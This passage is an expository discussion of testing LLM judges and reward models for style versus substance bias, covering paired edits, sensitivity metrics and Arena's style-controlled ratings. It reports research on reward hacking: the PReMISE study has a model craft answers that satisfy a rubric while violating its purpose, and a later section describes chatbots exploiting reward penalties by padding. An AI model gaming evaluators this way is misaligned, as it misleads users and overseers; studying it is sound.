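A paired edit changes only the style or only the substance of an answer, and the judge scores the answer before and after. Here are three edits to the plain deep answer to the copy question.

| Edit | What it alters | Contribution mark should |
|---|---|---|
| Add "What a wonderful question, and thank you for asking it." | Style | Stay at 4 |
| Replace "because two people are not one person" with "because only one can have your name" | Substance | Fall to 3 |
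| Replace "continuing your psychology is not the same as being you" with "the copy would not be you" | Substance | Fall to 3 |

The reason about names fails because two people can share a name. The other substance edit makes the conclusion stronger than the argument supports, since the case of two copies doesn't settle what happens when there is only one. The mark falls no lower than 3 because the closing question about what matters in survival is still worth a 3.

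In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues summarise a judge's responses to many such edits with two numbers. Invariance, $S$, is the share of style edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, $R$, is the share of substance edits that change it. A perfect judge has $S = 1$ and $R = 1$.

Neither invariance nor sensitivity means much without the other. A judge that gives every answer a 3 never changes its verdict, so it has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Averaging the two numbers doesn't help, because both of these useless judges average 0.5. A more informative measure is how much more often the verdict changes after a substance edit than after a style edit.

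In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 1,884 edits that made an answer worse and 516 that should not have affected its score. Chen and colleagues overlook this study when they write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on judges had measured only invariance. The results show how easily a developer can make a judge better at ignoring harmless edits but worse at detecting damaging ones. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers and explained its scores, 71% of the harmless edits left the score unchanged, as did 57% of the edits that damaged long pieces of writing. With a rubric, the figures rose to 96% and 85%. Someone who tested only the harmless edits would think the rubric had made the judge much better, when it had mostly made the judge less responsive to both kinds of edit.

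The rubric's 1-to-3 scale probably contributed to the judge's low sensitivity, because a judge may not lower a good answer's score by a whole level for a small flaw. Widening the scale to 5 levels helped slightly, so the results of a sensitivity test depend partly on the scale.

For contribution scores, only a change in the right direction should count. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged 493 of these pairs. Its verdicts on the two answers differed in the right direction for 37.7% of pairs and were the same for 39.6%. In the remaining 22.7%, it apparently preferred the wrong answer. Since $R$ counts any change of verdict, this judge would score 60.4%.

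Random variation can also look like a response to an edit. If a judge changes its verdict on 8% of answers when it simply scores them again, an $S$ of 0.92 is no evidence that style affected its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords the request to the judge, recommends reporting a judge's stability alongside its agreement with itself on repeated requests. To run the same check in a paired-edit test, the developer only has to include some unedited answers.

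A developer who uses pairwise comparison should let the judge declare a tie, because a tie is the right verdict when two answers differ only in style. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of judges that can also read images, harmless edits disrupted pairwise comparisons more than they disrupted scores for single answers.

### Judges that miss stronger claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. This quality is narrower than conceptual contribution, but a very small edit can change it. They used two kinds of substance edit. A scope edit makes a claim cover more cases, and a strength edit makes it more confident about the cases it already covers.

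The table shows how often the judges' verdicts changed after each edit. The examples are invented and start from the sentence "When done daily, the exercises may have reduced back pain in some nurses."

| Edit | Kind | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | "some nurses" becomes "all nurses" | 44.5% |
| Extend to another domain | Scope | "back pain" becomes "back and neck pain" | 44.5% |
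| Turn an observation into a general fact | Scope | "may have reduced" becomes "may reduce" | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | "nurses" becomes "hospital staff" | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | "When done daily" disappears | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | "reduced" becomes "markedly reduced" | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | 21.0% |

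On average, the judges had an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319, meaning they changed their verdict after only 5.5% of the style edits but missed about two thirds of the changes in what a claim said. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 0.093.

A judge can appear sensitive just because its verdicts change easily, so Chen and colleagues compared the judges when their verdicts were similarly stable under style edits. They asked each judge for a grade and turned the grades into verdicts using a threshold at which at least 90% of style edits left the verdict unchanged. The judges then caught 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven caught a larger share of scope edits than strength edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Both kinds of edit changed sentence length by similar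 amounts, so the judges weren't just missing smaller edits.

The division between scope and strength is less clear than those averages suggest. Removing "When done daily" makes a claim cover more situations, so it could count as a scope edit, and judges caught it about as often as they caught scope edits. Chen and colleagues mention another grouping that fits their results a little better, which separates explicit statements of what a claim covers from words of confidence and degree, such as "may" and "markedly".

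Judges of conceptual answers need to notice those small words. The first of the two sentences suggested earlier for improving the deep answer was "Perhaps a copy is you only if there is just one." Without "Perhaps", the answer asserts the non-branching view without support instead of offering it as a possible reply. If judges treat philosophy as these seven treated science, many would give both versions the same mark.

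There are several reasons not to generalise too quickly from the headline figures:

- The seven judges are mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might catch more.
- The study covers four domains, but the published results combine them.
- The style edits in the final figure cover formatting, formality and the order of clauses. They don't include padding, so an invariance of 0.945 tells us nothing about length bias.
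- The abstract reports that asking a model for accuracy makes it narrow its claims but state them more strongly. According to the paper itself, the researchers haven't yet measured this.

### Checking the edits

The test works only if the style edits leave the claims unchanged and the substance edits change them. A language model checking this may miss the same things as the judge being tested. Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, another to check them and others as the judges, but left the final decision to people. Three annotators looked at all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Pairs of annotators agreed in 85% of comparisons. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 substance edits and 96 of the 190 style edits.

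Padding caused most of the trouble. The model that wrote the edits often added phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but add a claim about what people know. The annotators found a change of meaning in 31 of the first 46 padded sentences. Telling the model to stop didn't work, but an automatic check for such phrases reduced the number to 5 in another 46 sentences.

The annotators still disagreed about added descriptions. One usually thought that edits like turning "aerosols" into "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The researchers therefore excluded this padding from the results.

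The adorned deep answer has a similar problem. It includes the line "continuing your psychology, precious as it is, is not the same as being you". The four added words mostly provide warmth, but they also add the claim that psychological continuity is valuable, which bears on the closing question about what matters in survival. A strict tester would leave them out, or at least ask several people whether they change the argument.

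Letting a model approve the edits can hide the weakness being tested, because the test would then contain only changes that a model already treats as important. In an early version of the study, Chen and colleagues kept a substance edit only if the checking model judged that it made the claim broader. In one check, the model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but judging it unimportant.

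*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two models that check edited texts by planting errors in the texts. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of the planted changes in strength. Requiring both models to approve an edit cut this to 18% at most. But a comparison with human labels on restaurant reviews showed that this rule also rejected half of the good edits. That loss is reasonable when edits are easy to produce, as long as people check a sample of the edits that remain.

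### Test sets that reward style

Ordinary test sets may have hidden this lack of sensitivity, because surface features alone predict many of their labels. Given pairs of answers, Chen and colleagues' predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of them. (The researchers describe this as a result across five public sets, but one of the five has ratings of single answers instead of pairs, so the range comes from four.)

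How far this can go depends on where the labels come from. Chen and colleagues also tried the predictors on a set that labelled each text by how it was produced, and the predictors got 99.6% of the pairs right. Even if all those labels were correct, agreement with them would be little evidence that a judge understood anything.

Part of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has a milder form of the same problem. That part contains 447 mathematics pairs, each with a reference solution written by a person and a faulty one written by a language model, so a reward model could get every pair right by recognising which solution the person wrote.

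The shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of RewardBench's pairs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's length control. Refusals may also contribute, because they are often short. In at least 354 of the 2,985 pairs, the correct answer refuses a dangerous or offensive request and the wrong one complies. If the refusal were shorter in all of those pairs and length were unrelated to correctness in the rest, choosing the shorter answer would be right about 56% of the time. Whatever the cause, developers should report how well a simple length rule does on their test set alongside the judge's score.

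Judges may all fall for the same trick, so agreement between them doesn't solve the problem either. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PReMISE* by having a model write answers that should score well on a rubric while violating its purpose. For example, a fluent reply might invent a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. Another model, which didn't see the scores, then identified which answers did violate that purpose. At first, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. After the researchers revised the rubrics, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward, the rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between the judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, so it didn't reflect the improvement.

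### Research ideas in fifteen versions

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleBench to test style and substance on longer texts. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants, which gave 15 versions of each idea including the original. Some versions change only the presentation, for instance by making it wordy, grand, overconfident or full of claims to novelty. Others change the substance:

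- The hollow version loses its supporting substance but keeps its persuasive presentation.
- The flawed version contains a weakness in its logic.
- The enriched version has more substance than the original.

Four versions each combine several changes. One, for example, combines a hollow idea with a grand vision and claims of novelty. A hollow answer to the copy question could keep everything in the adorned deep answer except the sentence explaining why both copies can't be you. It would still include the claim that psychology isn't enough, but no reason for it.

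The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues summarise the scores with three measures.

| Measure | What it calculates | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Style bias index | The average size of the score difference between a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase of it | 0 |
| Substance recognition rate | How often the version with better substance scores higher | 1 |
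| Adversarial win rate | How often a strong idea in plain prose beats a weak one with persuasive presentation | 1 |

The published formula for the style bias index looks more complicated. It subtracts the score for a plain version from both the restyled score and the paraphrase score, then takes the difference. The plain score cancels out:

$$|(J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})| = |J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{para}}|$$

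The index ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show whether the judge rewards or punishes the style, and random changes in the scores also raise the index. It also includes clarity, whose score changed most, by 1.185 points on average. A wordy rewrite can be less clear, so some of that change may be correct.

The two rates count a tie as a miss, so a rate near 0.5 doesn't mean the judge was guessing. Reporting ties separately would distinguish a judge that can't detect the difference from one that rates the weaker idea higher.

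In the tests, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, behaved much like a judge that always gives the same mark. Its style bias index was just 0.078 when it had background literature from the field, but it never scored the better idea higher, so both of its rates were zero.

Ji and colleagues trained a small model, SciStyleExtractor, to reduce the influence of style on the judge's scores. It reads an idea and writes a note that names the idea's style, estimates how far that style departs from neutral prose, and includes an instruction not to reward it. The judge then scores the original idea with the note beside it. The table shows the results before and after adding the note, averaged over three settings with different background literature.

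| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 to 0.38 | 80% to 89% | 90% to 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 to 0.62 | 14% to 57% | 12% to 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 to 0.51 | 46% to 88% | 57% to 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 to 0.49 | 62% to 69% | 63% to 83% |
| Average | 0.566 to 0.501 | 50.4% to 75.9% | 55.4% to 89.9% |

The average style bias fell only because of the two small judges. The two larger ones became more sensitive to style, even though the notes included instructions to ignore it. Perhaps the notes made them spread their scores out more, which would increase the differences between styles and break ties that had counted as misses. If the notes can label an idea as hollow or flawed, they may also identify the weak ideas for the judge. Testing the extractor on kinds of edit absent from its training data would show how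 much it has learned about style in general.

Just asking the judges to consider style made little difference, leaving the style bias index at 0.581 and the two rates at 55.1% and 57.1%. Notes from a stronger, untrained model raised adversarial wins to 85.3% but also raised the index to 0.999. With those notes, Qwen3.5-4B won every adversarial comparison, yet recognised better substance only 39% to 57% of the time. A judge could get this result by marking down anything persuasive, because the weak idea in adversarial comparisons is always the persuasive one. A fair test would also compare a weak idea in plain prose with a strong idea presented persuasively.

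The rates are less precise than the paper reports. Its "standard errors" match the formula $p(1-p)/100$, which is the variance of a rate from 100 comparisons. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, not 0.25. The large gains in the averages are still clear, but small differences between individual judges may be due to chance.

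People also checked a sample of the style edits. In the published table, 92.5% of 240 pairs kept the original substance, and 89.7% were of equal quality. (The paper's text gives 320 pairs and slightly higher percentages.) The version with the most hype kept the substance least often, in 87.5% of pairs.

This check didn't cover the hollow, flawed or enriched versions, so we don't know how often they were weaker or stronger than the plain ones. If DeepSeek-V3 sometimes left the substance in a "hollow" idea, the judge was right not to lower that idea's score. Because one model wrote every version, judges might also respond to patterns in its writing instead of the intended change.

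### Four scores for the copy answers

The four copy answers form a small paired-edit test because each level of depth appears in both styles. Suppose a judge gives them these marks out of 10 for conceptual contribution.

| | Plain | Adorned | Added by adornment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Shallow | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Added by depth | 4 | 2 | |

Depth adds 4 points in plain prose and 2 in adorned prose, so the average substance effect is 3 points. Adornment adds 3 points to the shallow answer and 1 to the deep one, so the average style effect is 2 points, though it should be zero.

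The judge correctly ranks the plain deep answer above the adorned shallow one, 7 to 6, and would get full credit in an adversarial comparison, but its bias toward adornment could easily reverse a closer comparison. The gap would have been 4 points if both answers had been plain, so adornment raised the shallow answer's score by 3. An answer of middling depth might get a 5 in plain prose, and if adornment added 2 points, it would tie with the plain deep answer.

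Adornment also raises the shallow answer's score three times as much as the deep one's, a difference the averages don't show. The judge may rely on style when an answer has no argument to assess. Or it may rarely give marks near 10, which leaves the deep answer less room to rise. To find out which, the developer could have the judge choose between the plain and adorned versions at each depth. If it picks the adorned version equally often for deep and shallow answers, the lack of room near the top of the scale is the more likely explanation.

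The same judge can look perfect or useless depending on how these marks are turned into verdicts. Four answers give only two style edits (adorning the deep answer and the shallow one) and two substance edits (deepening the plain answer and the adorned one).

| Pass mark | Answers that pass | $S$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All four | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | All except plain shallow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | Both deep answers | 1 | 1 |

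With a pass mark of 7, the judge gets a perfect result even though adornment added 3 points to one answer's mark. So a developer should report the average effects on the marks as well as $S$ and $R$.

One question can't establish any of this, because a single odd mark would change all the effects. A real test needs the same four kinds of answer for many questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) uses a larger version of this grid for chat, code, mathematics and safety, with both the right and the wrong answer written in several styles. A philosophical test could use the same design, though the "wrong" answer would have to be the one with the weaker argument.

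### The reverse test

The conversation score needs its own test, because a judge impressed by an argument might also rate the answer as friendlier or clearer than it is. The test can use the same kinds of edits, but the expected results change. Adding thanks for a wonderful question may now raise the score if the person likes such praise, while changing the argument should not affect the score unless it also changes how the answer works in the conversation.

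The shallow answers here deserve higher conversation marks because they are easier to follow and respond more directly to the question, so comparing them with the deep answers wouldn't be fair. A better edit is to replace "because two people are not one person" with "because only one can have your name". Both reasons are seven words long and about equally easy to read, but the one about names is a bad reason.

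Suppose the judge gives these conversation marks, on the scale from 1 to 5, for the curious adult who enjoys the adorned manner.

| | Plain | Adorned |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reason | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad reason | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The marks in the top row match those given earlier. The bottom row should match the top row, but the bad reason lowers the plain answer's mark by 0.6 points and the adorned answer's by 0.8, an average of 0.7. Adornment, which this person does enjoy, raises the mark by only 0.3 on average. This judge's conversation score therefore depends more on the quality of the argument than on the manner it is supposed to measure.

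The marks for the separate criteria can show why. If the answer loses marks for tone or length, neither of which has changed, the judge's opinion of the argument has affected the conversation score. A lower mark for ease of reading is more defensible, since a reader might stop and wonder what names have to do with it, but the judge should be able to point to the words that would confuse the reader.

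An edit that tests one score well can be unsuitable for testing the other. Replacing "continuing your psychology is not the same as being you" with "the copy would not be you" weakens the argument, so it is a good test of the contribution score. But it also answers the person's question more directly, so a judge should raise the conversation score.

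## Removing style before or after scoring

Adornment raised the shallow answer's contribution score by 3 points out of 10 in the invented example, although it added no argument. A developer who finds a bias like this can look for a better judge or try to correct for style. They can do this before scoring, by putting every answer into the same plain form, or afterwards, by adjusting the scores using an estimate of how much style affects them.

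Rewriting handles one answer at a time, so it suits a developer who wants to score each answer's contribution, but someone has to check the rewrites. Statistical adjustment takes little effort and works on votes already cast, but it corrects only for measured features, and only on average.

### Scoring a neutral version

The rewriter, a person or a language model, lists the answer's claims, inferences and objections in short, plain sentences. Here is the result for the adorned shallow answer.

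| Original | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| What a wonderful question, and thank you for asking it. | (Nothing) |
| It touches something most of us carry quietly through our lives. | Many people wonder about this. |
| Perhaps it depends on what we mean by that small, mysterious word "you". | The answer may depend on the meaning of "you". |
| The copy would wake with your memories and character, with every summer and every sorrow in its place, so in one sense you would survive. | The copy would have your memories and character, so in one sense you would survive. |
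| Yet your original body, the one that carried you this far, would be gone, so in another sense you would not. | Your original body would be gone, so in another sense you would not. |
| Philosophers have disagreed about this for a very long time, and there is no settled answer. | Philosophers have long disagreed, and there is no settled answer. |
| Maybe learning to live beside such a question is part of the journey. | You may have to accept not knowing. |

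The neutral version has 59 words instead of 109. It changes "perhaps" to "may" rather than dropping it, because removing the doubt could change the claim. It keeps each "so" because a list of claims would lose the inferences. It contains no objections because the answer has none.

Someone other than the rewriter should then compare the two versions. The checker points to the original words that support each neutral sentence, which catches anything the rewriter added. To catch anything lost, they also go through the original sentence by sentence, either finding each sentence's content in the neutral version or agreeing that it had none.

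One rater reads the question, any earlier turns and the neutral version, then scores contribution. Another scores conversational competence from the original. This separates the scores more thoroughly than asking the same judge twice, because the contribution rater never sees the original wording. The neutral version should get a 2 for contribution, the same as the plain shallow answer.

### Where rewriting goes wrong

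The rewriter may repair a weak argument. A language model is trained on many discussions of personal identity, so it can easily supply a step that the answer lacks. It might turn "in another sense you would not" into "the copy would not be you, because two bodies in different places are two different people." The answer would then get credit for a reason it didn't give. A generous reader can do the same for a vague critique, but here the contribution rater can't see what the original said.

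A developer can measure this with answers that have a known gap. The hollow version of the deep answer omits the reason why both copies can't be you, so it should get a 3. If the rewriter adds that reason to 15 of 100 such answers and they get a 4, the average rises by only 0.15, but 15 answers get full credit for an argument they didn't contain. The version with the bad reason about names is a good second test, since a rewriter might replace that reason with a better one.

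The rewriter may also drop an example that the argument needs. "Psychological continuity is not sufficient for identity" summarizes the deep answers well, but the claim is unsupported without the example of the two copies. The instructions should therefore require the rewriter to keep every case that supports a claim and remove only decorative details, such as the two people's morning coffee.

Finally, the rewriter has a style of its own. Rewriting every answer gives them all roughly the same style, which keeps the comparison fair. But if it rewrites only the adorned answers, the judge will compare the rewriter's plain prose with the plain prose of the answers it left unchanged.

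Li and colleagues avoided a related problem when they added polished and padded versions of answers to existing test sets. They altered only pairs in which the same model had written both answers, because answers from different models already differ in style. They also made the changes with a version of GPT-4o, to match the model that had written the originals. They were cautious also because rewriting can invalidate a human vote. Someone who preferred the adorned shallow answer to the plain deep one might have voted the other way on neutral versions. So a developer who tests a contribution judge on neutral versions needs experts to rate those versions too.

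### Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's traces

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of an answer, such as length or positive sentiment. Comparing average scores for answers with and without the attribute isn't enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Rewriting an answer to change only the attribute is better, but the language model doing the rewriting may also fix typos or tidy the grammar. The paper's method can measure the attribute's effect despite these unwanted changes.

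Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For an adorned answer $y$, the estimated effect of adornment on a judge's score $J$ is

$$J(\text{adorn}(\text{plain}(y))) - J(\text{plain}(y))$$

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so any change that it always makes appears in both and cancels out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues used film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. Here are the scores that a reward model gave to one review with typos in 30% of its words.

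| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | -7.6 |
| First rewrite, starting with a consonant | "Great to see some of" | -5.6 |
| Second rewrite, starting with a vowel | "It was great to see some of" | -5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from two rewrites over the whole set stayed near zero, while the estimates from one rewrite and from simple averages became increasingly inaccurate.

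For real reward models, too, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. They tested too few reward models to establish this, and the claim also depends on what the rewriter adds when it makes an answer longer. Double rewriting is affordable, though, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

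Suppose a judge gives the adorned shallow answer to the copy question a 6 for contribution. A model strips the adornment, and the judge gives the result a 4. The model then restores the adornment, and the judge gives the restored version a 7. Comparing the stripped version with the original suggests that adornment adds 2 points, while comparing it with the restored version suggests 3. The gap between 6 and 7 is a sign that the rewriter changed something besides the adornment, such as making the sentences tidier.

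Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two main assumptions, and philosophical answers could violate both. One is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model may add claims when it adds adornment, as with "precious as it is", whereas removing adornment shouldn't introduce any.

The other assumption is that those unwanted changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. In the earlier invented marks, adornment added 3 points to a shallow answer but 1 to a deep one. If the rewriter improved the shallow answer's argument while removing its adornment, both rewrites would contain the better argument. The method might then estimate the effect of style as 1 point, when adornment had added 3 to the original answer.

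There is also no independent measure of how good the rewrites are, so someone still has to read a sample. The result is an average effect on the judge, so it doesn't provide a corrected mark for any particular answer.

The style bias index of Ji and colleagues uses a paraphrase as its baseline for a similar reason, while their SciStyleExtractor avoids rewriting altogether.

### Adjusting the votes

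When people choose between two chatbots' answers, a developer can add style to the formula that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(a - b + \gamma z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, and $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, measured in standard deviations. For length, $z = 1$ means A's answer is longer by one standard deviation of the differences in the data. The weight $\gamma$ is how much that difference helps A. The values of $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are the ones that together best fit all the votes.

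Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, or log-odds of 0.40. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and $z$ is always 1, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.40. The remaining 0.15 is the difference in strength, so A should win about 54% of the time at equal length. If A's answers had been two standard deviations longer, the same 60% win rate would imply a difference in strength of -0.10. A would then win 47.5% of the time at equal length, and B would be the stronger chatbot.

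If A's answers are always longer by the same amount, we can't estimate $\gamma$ from comparisons between these two chatbots alone. A 60% win rate could mean that A is stronger and length doesn't help, or that the two are equal and length helps a lot. Estimating $\gamma$ requires comparisons in which the length difference varies, including those between other chatbots. We then have to assume that length helps A about as much as it helps the others.

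The same limitation applies to marks for single answers. Adornment added an average of 2 points in the invented grid, so a developer might subtract 2 from each adorned answer's mark. This would give the right average, but the deep answer would fall from 8 to 6, one point below its plain version, and the shallow answer would fall from 6 to 4, one point above its plain version.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

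Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four style features to the ratings: the length of the answer and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the difference between the two answers is divided by their total and then normalised. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts as 0.33 before normalising if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 500 and 520.

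An earlier correction, length-controlled AlpacaEval, applied a similar idea to a benchmark where an LLM judge compared each model's answers with a baseline's. It estimated how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. According to LMSYS, the correction used $\tanh(d/s)$, where $d$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. This gives the two pairs above the same value, since both differ by 20 tokens. The function also levels off, so if $s$ is 200 tokens, a lead of 400 counts as 0.96 and a lead of 800 as almost 1.

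The table shows the weights that LMSYS found on Arena. A larger weight means that the feature did more to predict the votes.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length mattered most. The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once length was in the formula, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A feature's weight can include the effect of something missing from the formula.

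The choice of features also affected the rankings.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in this overall ranking it was 6th both before and after the full adjustment. Claude 3 Opus ranks anywhere from 8th to 16th, depending on what counts as style.

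Arena still uses this method, and anyone can inspect its software in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Arena publishes ratings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so the search leaderboard would show unadjusted ratings by default while the team studied this. A style weight from ordinary chat might also be unsuitable for philosophical questions.

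The same formula can correct for things other than style. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes collected during ongoing chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time.

### When the longer answer has more to say

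The main objection to adjusting for length is that an answer may be longer because it contains another good argument. The plain deep answer to the copy question has 70 words and the plain shallow one has 46, and the extra 24 words add substance. On Arena's measure of relative length, before normalising, the gap between them is 0.21. The gap between the adorned shallow answer and the plain deep one is 0.22, although the longer answer there has less substance. The adjustment would therefore lower the deep answer's score in the first comparison about as much as the shallow answer's score in the second.

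For the same reason, a positive $\gamma$ doesn't prove that people like length. The formula has no term for arguments, so when an extra argument wins the vote, the formula attributes the win to length. In the example with log-odds of 0.40, A might deserve all of its 60%, in which case adjusting it to 54% would be a mistake.

The estimate of $\gamma$ can also be too small, which would let padding keep some of its advantage. This could happen if chatbots tend to ramble when they have little to say, because voters may then reject many long answers for their weak content even though they like length.

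LMSYS's analysis is observational, meaning that nobody controlled which answers were long, and LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality. One of its examples is an answer with step-by-step reasoning, which can be both longer and better.

Neutral versions could help here. An expert could read them and count the steps that score at least 3 for contribution. If $k$ is the difference between A's count and B's, the formula becomes

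$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(a - b + \gamma z + \lambda k)$$

where $\lambda$ is the value voters place on an extra step. Now $\gamma$ describes the effect of length among answers with the same number of good steps. When calculating adjusted ratings, the developer should remove only the length term and leave the credit for the extra steps. The count is crude, since one excellent argument can be worth more than two passable ones, but it is better than treating every extra word as style.

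### Better ways to estimate the effect

A developer can reduce the need for adjustment by asking every chatbot for the same length, say about 70 words. The adorned shallow answer would have to be 39 words shorter, and an answer that used half its words for praise would have less room for an argument. This tests how well chatbots use limited space, but it shows less about how they normally answer, and it puts a chatbot at a disadvantage if its argument needs 150 words. The limit also doesn't control for voice, because a 70-word answer still has room for words like "mystery" and "journey".

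Comparing answers only within the same question removes another source of confusion. Suppose two answers about a train time have 10 and 20 words and get marks of 4 and 5, while two answers to the copy question have 70 and 110 words and get 2 and 3. Longer answers tend to get lower marks across all four, even though the longer answer to each question gets one mark more. Pairwise votes already compare answers to the same question, but a developer using single marks has to adjust for the question separately. Even then, the longer answer may have earned its higher mark by being better.

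Randomised style edits deal with that problem more directly. The developer makes a plain and a padded version of each answer, then randomly picks which one the judge compares with a fixed rival answer. Good arguments can then be more common among the padded answers only by chance. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown.

Suppose such a trial finds that one standard deviation of padding raises a chatbot's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, or 0.12 in log-odds. Replacing the 0.25 estimated from ordinary votes with 0.12 raises A's adjusted log-odds to 0.28 and its expected win rate from 54% to 57%. The remaining 0.13 of the original estimate would probably have come from the better content of longer answers. The result applies only to the kind of padding in the trial, and only if that padding adds no claims.

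### What the adjustment leaves behind

Ratings can still reflect any style that isn't in the formula. The adorned shallow answer has no headers, lists or bold type, so length is the only one of Arena's four original features that could capture its adornment. If the musing voice won votes independently of length, the adjusted rating would still include them. In the running case, if 0.10 of A's remaining 0.15 advantage came from its voice, its advantage in everything else would be only 0.05, or a win rate of 51%.

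LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from April 2025 extended the formula to cover tone and emoji. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure isn't adjusted for length or for which models wrote the replies. In the full formula, the weight for length was 0.238, and the weights for tone were much smaller, from -0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Even so, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell after the changes, while Claude 3.7 rose.

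That scale would not distinguish a friendly answer from one that sounds profound. A developer could ask a model to rate how philosophical each answer sounds and add this rating to the formula, but the model might well give high ratings to answers that make distinctions and raise objections. The adjustment would then penalise distinctions and objections, which a contribution score should reward.

Even a perfect style adjustment doesn't turn general votes into contribution scores, because people also vote for answers that are easier to follow or more useful. To get contribution scores, the developer needs to ask voters which answer contributes more, then adjust those votes for style if necessary.

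### Training on adjusted scores

Errors in an adjustment matter more when a developer uses the adjusted score as a reward, because the chatbot can learn to exploit them. Suppose a reward model gives 0.30 points for a good argument of 40 words and 0.10 for 20 words of filler, and the developer subtracts a fixed amount for each word.

| Penalty per word | Net reward for the argument | Net reward for the filler |
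|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.006 | 0.06 | -0.02 |
| 0.010 | -0.10 | -0.10 |

The chatbot still gains by padding under the smallest penalty, and it gains by leaving out the argument under the largest. Only a penalty between 0.005 and 0.0075 gives it a reason to cut the filler but keep the argument, and those limits would change with a different argument or different filler.

Researchers have tried to separate length from quality during training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park and colleagues add a length term to a method that trains a chatbot on preference votes without a separate reward model. *ODIN* (2024) instead uses a reward model with two outputs, one that should follow length and one that should be unrelated to it, and trains the chatbot with only the second.

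The objection about good arguments also applies to the two outputs, although they seem to remove length bias without requiring a choice of penalty. The contribution marks for the copy answers are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and their correlation with word count is 0.26. These marks are not based on length, but a score with no correlation with length would have to get some of them wrong.

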